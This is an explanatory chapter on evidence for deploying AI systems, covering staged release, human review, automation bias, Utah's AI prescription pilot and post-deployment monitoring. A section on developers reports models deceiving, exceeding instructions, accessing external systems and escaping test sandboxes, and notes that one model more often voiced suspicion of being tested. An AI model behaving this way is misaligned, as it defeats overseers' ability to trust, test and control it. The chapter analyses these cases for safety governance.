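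Zhao and colleagues describe a practice of letting operators use a system before the evidence is sufficient, provided they accept the risk and restrict the use to keep that risk small. Operators can relax the restrictions as confidence grows. Pan and colleagues would limit early use of AI in maintenance work to tasks that a person confirms, such as finding records of similar failures, and would block irreversible actions until the controls have worked in practice. They suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account. This is good advice for agents with many permissions. For a system that can only write "urgent" or "routine", the protection depends almost entirely on the person who confirms the answer.

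### When a human check is weak

If an AI system and its reviewer each miss 2% of urgent letters, both will probably miss the same letter more often than those rates suggest. They would both miss only 0.04% of urgent letters, or fewer than one a year, if their mistakes were independent. However, Zhao and colleagues note that both parts of a system with a backup are likely to fail on the same difficult case. A vague letter, for example, may mislead the reviewer for the same reason that it misled the AI.

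Reviewers also defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 46%. About a third of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong. Mistakes would be far rarer at the hospital, so reviewers would have even less reason to stay alert.

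If a system missed 2% of urgent patients and the hospital's reviewers caught half of those misses, 20 urgent patients a year would still join the wrong queue. That is better than the staff's 40, but about 25 times as many as there would be if the reviewers' mistakes were independent of the system's.

Reviewers don't always defer to a system. Those checking DERM, the skin cancer system, overturned many of its discharge decisions. A check is more likely to be weak when mistakes are rare, when the reviewer sees the system's answer first, when checking properly takes about as long as doing the work, and when nobody measures what the reviewer catches. All four conditions could apply to the hospital. Reading 36,000 routine letters a year for two minutes each takes 1,200 hours, so a manager who bought the system to save time will want people to read faster.

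Professional work can also fail in this way. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, with apparent AI-generated errors including nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation. Several people normally handle such a report before a client receives it, and any of them could have looked up the quotation.

The hospital could have reviewers grade each letter before they see the system's answer. This would remove most of their deference to the system, but also most of the time the system saves. Planting known mistakes among the letters and counting how many the reviewers catch would take less time. If they catch 270 of 360 in a year, the hospital has measured a catch rate of 75%. That rate holds only while the hospital keeps planting mistakes, because knowing about them helps keep reviewers alert.

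In the case above, the system met the 1% limit, but the hospital couldn't show that it met the limit on deaths. If the hospital's decision rule allowed partial approval, it could reasonably have staff grade the letters for the cancer and heart clinics without seeing the AI's answer, and let the system sort the rest. The hospital would then have to recalculate the death rate for the remaining letters, where a delay should be less likely to kill.

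### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

Developers of the most capable models find this decision harder because they can't list every use in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches a "High" threshold, the company doesn't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" threshold requires such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework largely leaves it to them to judge whether the risk has been sufficiently reduced.

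Developers mostly respond to these thresholds by adding safeguards rather than refusing to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced its response to an incident in which an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was tightening its controls and rewriting the framework, and had paused its largest planned frontier training run. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

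Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was planned for October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model then. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, which was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

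This is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse a release, but weaker evidence that it followed a rule fixed in advance, because people outside the company don't know what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. That sounds more like a trade-off than an absolute limit. The trade-off may have been sensible, since persistence is useful and some unauthorised actions are trivial, but another company could weigh the same results and release the model.

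On the same day, OpenAI published early guidelines for assurance cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This puts the decision before release, which makes sense if a model can do harm inside the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new abilities emerge as models improve.

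OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour after release. OpenAI also said that month that new safety requirements could slow its releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the limits of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour as evidence about alignment. Outsiders still have limited means of checking the results. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found that a pilot scheme for outside evaluators appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

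Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after rating its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) gives some of the evidence. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had already released. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A reader of the assurance case would want to know how much of the fall from 39% would remain if the model did not suspect a test. The rating "low" also has the same weakness as the words in the NHS risk matrix, because nobody can show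 that it was wrong by counting incidents.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in some circumstances regardless of what its competitors did. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organisers of the statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", cite that decision and also object that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The first objection has force because a threshold fixed in advance is meant to bind a company when stopping becomes expensive. Outsiders learn little from the promise if the company can remove the threshold before then.

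The defence is that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful competitors, leaving the public no safer. A promise the company no longer thinks it should keep would also mislead people who rely on it. This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional pause, but a less convincing one against binding limits in general, because Anthropic could have replaced the pause with one that depends on what competitors do. Each competitor can also make the same argument, and if they all accept it, no developer will stop.

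*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this would effectively slow a loop in which each model immediately improves the next. The commitment is specific enough to check, but outsiders would need the training dates and usage records to do so. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as confidence in safety grows. People would have to agree on how to measure that difference before they could apply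 the limits.

### Cases written to justify a decision

An author who knows that the organisation wants to say yes can write a persuasive assurance case for almost any system. The author picks favourable tests and describes each weakness as acceptable, and the result looks the same as an honest case.

A safety assessment can miss dangers when the people doing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise and missed dangers that careful work should have found. People might make the same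 assumption about a new AI system because its supplier is famous or its demonstration was impressive.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, traces the problem to confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is. She recommends that they look for ways it could be unsafe. The hospital could pay somebody to argue from the same results that the letter sorter is unfit. Someone looking for flaws would probably find row D within a day.

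Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people who know how the system is used, and suggested calling them "risk cases". A weak link in the argument is harder to hide in a five-row table than in a 500-page document. The hospital can also write down and date its decision rule before testing, list every test it ran, including those that went badly, and attach any unanswered objections to the approval.

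An organisation can follow all these steps and still appoint a timid critic or ignore a good one. Its past decisions are a more telling check. If the hospital has assessed 20 systems and approved every one on the original terms, either all 20 happened to be suitable as proposed or the cases are not affecting its decisions.

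## Widening use in stages as evidence grows

The hospital in the invented example has decided to let the letter sorter grade everything except cancer and heart letters, which staff will keep grading. The hospital still has no record of how the system performs in real use. It can build one through a staged release, which widens the system's use in steps, each depending on the results of the previous one.

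Each stage needs an entry test, a limit on the harm a failure can cause, a stopping rule and a way to return to the previous stage. The hospital might set them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | Entry test | Limit on harm | Stopping rule | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | No misses in the 299-letter test and no absolute limit broken | Staff grade every letter without seeing the system's grades | A third missed urgent letter, or any unauthorised action | Switch the system off |
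| Checked output | At most two misses in 628 urgent letters | Staff read every letter marked routine before it joins the queue | Staff find eight misses within 12 weeks | Staff grade every letter themselves |
| Checked samples | Fewer than eight misses found in 12 weeks, and staff caught at least 75% of planted mistakes | Two departments only, where staff read one routine letter in ten | A miss that seriously harms a patient, or a sharp change in weekly counts | Staff read everything again within a day, including recent routine letters |
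| No routine review | At most two misses in a fresh test of 628 urgent letters | The hospital adds one department at a time, and family doctors see every grade | As for checked samples, or any unannounced change of version | Enough trained staff remain to take over within a day |

### Shadow running

During shadow running, the system grades each letter as it arrives, through the software staff will later use. Unlike a test on archived letters, this exposes the system to current referral forms, scanner faults and database failures. The hospital receives about 38 urgent letters a week, so collecting 628 takes about 16 weeks.

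Consultants then read the letters on which the system and the staff disagree. If the system wrongly marks 5% of routine letters as urgent, that is about seven letters per working day. The consultants should read them the same day, because some may be urgent letters that staff missed. They should not know which grade came from the system. This makes an exception to the rule that nobody uses the system's output, but the hospital could hardly leave those patients in the wrong queue for the sake of the experiment.

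If the staff and the system both wrongly mark a letter routine, comparing their decisions won't reveal the error. Over 16 weeks, they would agree that about 11,000 letters were routine. If three of those were really urgent, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a one-in-four chance of including any. The hospital therefore also has to trace late diagnoses back to their letters, which can take months. Until then, the true number of misses may be higher than its count.

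### Checked output and checked samples

In the next stage, the hospital acts on the system's grades, but staff read every letter it marks routine. They stop using the system if they find eight urgent letters among these. The hospital receives about 460 urgent letters in 12 weeks. If the system misses 1% of them, which is within its limit, and staff catch 75% of the misses, they should find three or four. The chance that they find eight and stop the system anyway is about 2.5%. If the system misses 3%, the chance that they find at least eight is about 80%.

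If staff caught only 40% of the misses, the chance of stopping the 3% system would fall to about 20%, and the low count would make the system look better than it is. The entry test for the next stage therefore includes the share of planted mistakes that staff catch.

The hospital could make a similar error when it moves to checking samples. Staff who read a tenth of the routine letters will find about a tenth as many misses, even if the system hasn't improved. The hospital has to divide the misses by the number of letters read before comparing the two stages.

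Returning to sorting without the AI system also becomes harder if staff get no practice. Staff who haven't sorted a letter for a year will be slower and may make more mistakes, so the hospital could have them sort one day's letters unaided every month. This would also keep its measurement of their miss rate up to date.

### Confidence built from early safe use

Confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and co-authors that Salako and Muhammad describe, can help decide how large each step should be. It applies conservative Bayesian inference to staged release. An organisation keeps early use small to contain the risk. After each safe period, it calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance that a further period of a given length will also be free of failures.

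A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure that the sorter has no fault that could make it lose a letter without raising an alarm. If such a fault does exist, the hospital makes no claim about how often it loses letters. Call the hospital's prior confidence *q* and the unknown loss rate *p*. After *n* letters without a loss, the chance of at least one loss in the next *m* is

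(1 − *q*)[(1 − *p*)^*n* − (1 − *p*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The hospital then uses whichever *p* makes this chance largest. A fault that often lost letters would probably have appeared already, and one that loses them extremely rarely is unlikely to appear in the next period, so the worst case lies in between. The worst case depends only on *q* and on the size of the next step relative to all the safe use so far.

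| Size of the next step | Highest chance of a loss if *q* is 90% | If *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the safe use so far | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Equal to it | 2.6% | 17% |
| Ten times as large | 7.3% | 40% |

After sorting 10,000 letters safely, the hospital could sort another 1,000 with at most a 0.4% chance of losing one. If the supplier instead sold the system to other hospitals and the next step was 100,000 letters, the upper limit on that chance would be 7.3%. A supplier that doubles the system's total use at every step never gets the limit below 2.6%, however long the safe record becomes. To make each step safer than the last, the supplier has to expand use more slowly than that.

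Before any use, the limit is 10%, which is the hospital's doubt about the system. At that point, only restrictions on use, such as shadow running, can protect patients. The hospital must also justify its prior confidence in the system, and these limits no longer hold once the system loses a letter. The method suits failures that should never happen. The hospital expects the system to miss some urgent letters, so it should keep counting those against the 1% limit.

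The next step must also resemble the earlier ones. Safe use on letters about adults is weak evidence that use on letters about children will be safe. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method for safety-relevant machine-learning components that keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updates it as evidence accumulates. The hospital could similarly keep a separate record for each department.

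### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is trying a staged release with real patients. The state let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot launched in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one. Utah waived its own rules for the pilot, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

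Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The signed contract, which the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), instead requires review for the first 250 patients in total.

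| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 renewals per class would have meant at least 2,250 reviews instead of 250. If patients requested all 190 drugs equally often, only about four of the first 250 renewals would be for apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. A good overall result would therefore be weak evidence about those three drugs.

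The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the system, but does not set the results required to pass. The ways to stop or bypass the system are clearer. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, patients can ask for a doctor, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.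 Doctors also judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious, and the state said such caution was welcome in a new system.

Even 250 reviews without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2% failure rate, the system would fail about 240 of 20,000 patients. If the next 1,000 reviews were also clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.24%, or 48 of those patients.

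Agreement between doctors and the system is also weak evidence of safety. The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if the system failed to learn that a patient was pregnant, a doctor could agree with it and both would be wrong. The 97% figure is also biased upward, because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed, and their answers could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and their agreement doesn't show what happened to the patients. But a doctor who asks for a blood test hasn't found a dangerous renewal, so neither the 9% nor the remaining 3% is a failure rate.

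Sampling in phase three will find few rare mistakes. If the system issues 20,000 renewals in a year and 20 are seriously wrong, a 5% sample has about a 36% chance of missing all 20, and a 10% sample has about a 12% chance. The state will need other ways to learn of harm, such as pharmacists' reports and hospital admissions.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the launch and argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. Doctronic replied that doctors oversaw every prescription in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

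The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gave the same reason, added that officials could change or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the data. This answer is reasonable for phase one, although a doctor's check is weaker when the AI has collected all the information. It doesn't address the objection to phase three, when nobody will review most renewals.

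Soon afterwards, in a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) recommended tighter limits on the pilot. It proposed removing flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs from the list. Patients on the three anti-clotting drugs would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, and the case would go to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The office also wanted Doctronic to drop a clause in its terms of service that disclaims liability for malpractice.

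The office did not propose requiring access to patients' full medical records. It argued that pharmacists and online doctors often renew prescriptions without full records, so requiring them would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet. But it acknowledged that missing records matter most for chronic diseases, the kind the pilot treats, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see and question the patient. Encouraging access is probably enough while a doctor approves each renewal, but the state should reconsider before phase three.

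About three months after the launch of the pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reported no serious safety incidents, but a red-team test had found potential weaknesses and there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state later began an independent review, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state had continued phase-one reviews beyond the minimum.

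*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The contract's initial 12 months ended later that month, and continuing would require the one extension it allows, which can last up to 12 more months.

In October, Utah also announced new medical pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In one pilot, Nolla Health's system issues initial prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three phases: doctors approve every prescription for 100 patients, then conduct daily reviews of prescriptions already issued to another 500, and then check a weekly sample. A hundred reviews with no failures would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. That may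 be acceptable because the system chooses from preapproved treatments and can't prescribe pills, so most mistakes should do less harm than a wrong heart drug.

### What a comparison group adds

Nobody can tell from Utah's results whether 91% agreement is good, because the state didn't report how often two doctors agree about the same renewals without the AI. A comparison group would provide that baseline, and researchers can also compare what happens to patients.

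A randomised trial in Sweden, with about 106,000 women, produced evidence on AI-supported breast cancer screening in stages. Radiologists examined some women's scans with AI support, while two radiologists examined each of the others without it. Interim results showed that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to an ecancer report on the trial (January 2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) later reported that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms.

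A study that measured agreement could have made the same system look worse, because it would have counted a disagreement whenever the AI helped a radiologist find a cancer that two others would have missed. The Swedish researchers instead followed the women and counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, even in such a large trial. The evidence that AI support found more cancers at screening is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevented later ones from appearing. The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show that the AI could read scans alone.

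The hospital could randomly assign letters to the system or to staff. It would need about 2,300 urgent letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 2% miss rate. Collecting them would take one hospital more than two years, so several hospitals could share the trial. Shadow running needs far fewer letters because the system and the staff both grade every one, but it can't show how staff behave once they rely on the system.

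### When results don't carry over

Results from even a good trial may not carry over to another setting. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 reached conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone…* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Teachers led the sessions, and stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports a test of Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor added, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The gains were small and similar to those from the exercises alone, and students seldom used the tutor.

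The third trial involved 30 instructors at an American university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring…* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course.

Together, these trials show that "AI tutors work" is too broad a claim, but they differed in their products, students, supervision and measures of learning, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A school that wants the Sierra Leone result should at least copy the teacher-led sessions and check whether its students use the tutor. Likewise, a hospital that buys the letter sorter because it worked elsewhere should copy how it was used there. If staff at the other hospital reread every routine letter and its own staff don't, its patients lack a safeguard that the other hospital's patients had.

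### Monitoring the failure rate

Once a system is in use, people look for a trend in its failures, and California's self-driving test data show how easily they can see one that isn't there. Pan and colleagues estimated that Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2.1% a month between December 2017 and November 2019. If disengagements happened independently at a smoothly changing rate, the standard error was 1.1 percentage points, so the estimated fall was 1.9 standard errors from zero. That looks like weak evidence of improvement.

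Failures tend to cluster in time. A week of heavy rain or a faulty update can cause many disengagements, and the next month may have few. Pan and colleagues measured this unevenness by comparing each month's count with the number their model predicted.

φ = sum of [(observed − expected)² / expected] / degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of quantities the model estimates. If failures are independent, φ should be close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance of the counts was about twice what the simple model assumed. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03 raises it to 1.6 points. The estimated fall is then 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. Pony AI's counts were even more uneven, with a φ of 2.99, but its rate fell by about 14% a month, which is large enough to remain distinguishable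 from zero after the same correction.

The hospital needs the same correction for its alarms. Suppose the system normally marks about 75 letters a week as urgent and one week marks only 50. If the counts are independent, chance alone would produce a week that low only once in several hundred weeks, but if they are as uneven as Waymo's, it would happen about once a year. The hospital should calculate φ during shadow running, before deciding which counts should trigger an alarm.

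Monitoring a count like this can reveal a change quickly. By contrast, rereading a random tenth of the routine letters would find only about two misses a year if the system missed 1% of urgent letters, and about six if it missed 3%. The hospital could also send the system a fixed set of urgent letters every day and look for changed answers. This would reveal many changes to the model but wouldn't show that family doctors had started using a new form, so the hospital needs the weekly counts as well.

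Pan and colleagues recommend that the response to an alarm grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to pausing the system, asking a person to confirm an action, blocking the action or isolating the system. The hospital might begin by reading all of that week's routine letters.

### Waymo's record without drivers

Disengagements stop being a useful measure when no driver is on board to take over, so evaluators have to judge Waymo's later record by crashes and injuries. The crash rate from the independent study, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, is much stronger evidence than any pre-release test could have provided.

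This evidence still covers many versions of the software. Crashes are frequent enough for Waymo to check a new version fairly soon. If that version also crashed 1.28 times per million miles, about 3 million miles of driving would give Waymo a 90% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the version's rate was below 4.06 per million miles. Deaths are far too rare to check that quickly. A new version could have fewer minor crashes but more deadly ones, so Waymo can't assume that a low crash rate means a low death rate.

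### Retesting after a change

The hospital faces the same problem whenever the letter sorter changes. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it could affect. The hospital could agree on rules like these with the supplier before the first stage begins.

| Change | What the hospital retests | Where use resumes |
|---|---|---|
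| A new model | Everything, with fresh urgent letters | Shadow running |
| A new prompt or setting | The old and new versions on the same letters | Checked output |
| A new scanner or database | Missing pages and failed lookups | The same stage, with larger samples |
| A new department or referral form | Letters of the new kind | Shadow running for those letters |
| New reviewers, or less time to read | The share of planted mistakes they catch | Checked output |
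| A change the supplier didn't announce | Everything, unless the supplier can show that the change was minor | Checked output at once, then as for the type of change |

A full test requires consultants to read nearly 6,000 letters to find 299 urgent ones, so the hospital couldn't repeat it every month. For a smaller change, it can run the old and new versions on the same 6,000 letters and have consultants read only those that get different grades. Suppose there are 90 such letters, and the new version missed seven urgent ones that the old version caught but caught none that the old version missed. Chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time, so the hospital should reject the update. This method measures only the difference between the versions, so the hospital must already have good evidence about the old one.

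Ten updates that each look harmless could together double a system's miss rate from 1% to 2% if each raised it by 0.1 percentage points. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns of similar "scope creep" in Utah, where a supplier might make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original system received. The hospital should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed a full test, and repeat the full test at least once a year.

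Some systems may also change themselves by storing what they have learned or rewriting their own instructions. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change that the system keeps as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after. They would also have a person confirm any change with serious consequences.

An urgent security repair may have to go live before anyone can test it fully. Staff should then read every routine letter until the tests are finished. The supplier should keep the previous version available, because the hospital may need to return to it the same day. If the supplier has already withdrawn that version, the hospital's only fallback is to have its own staff do the work.
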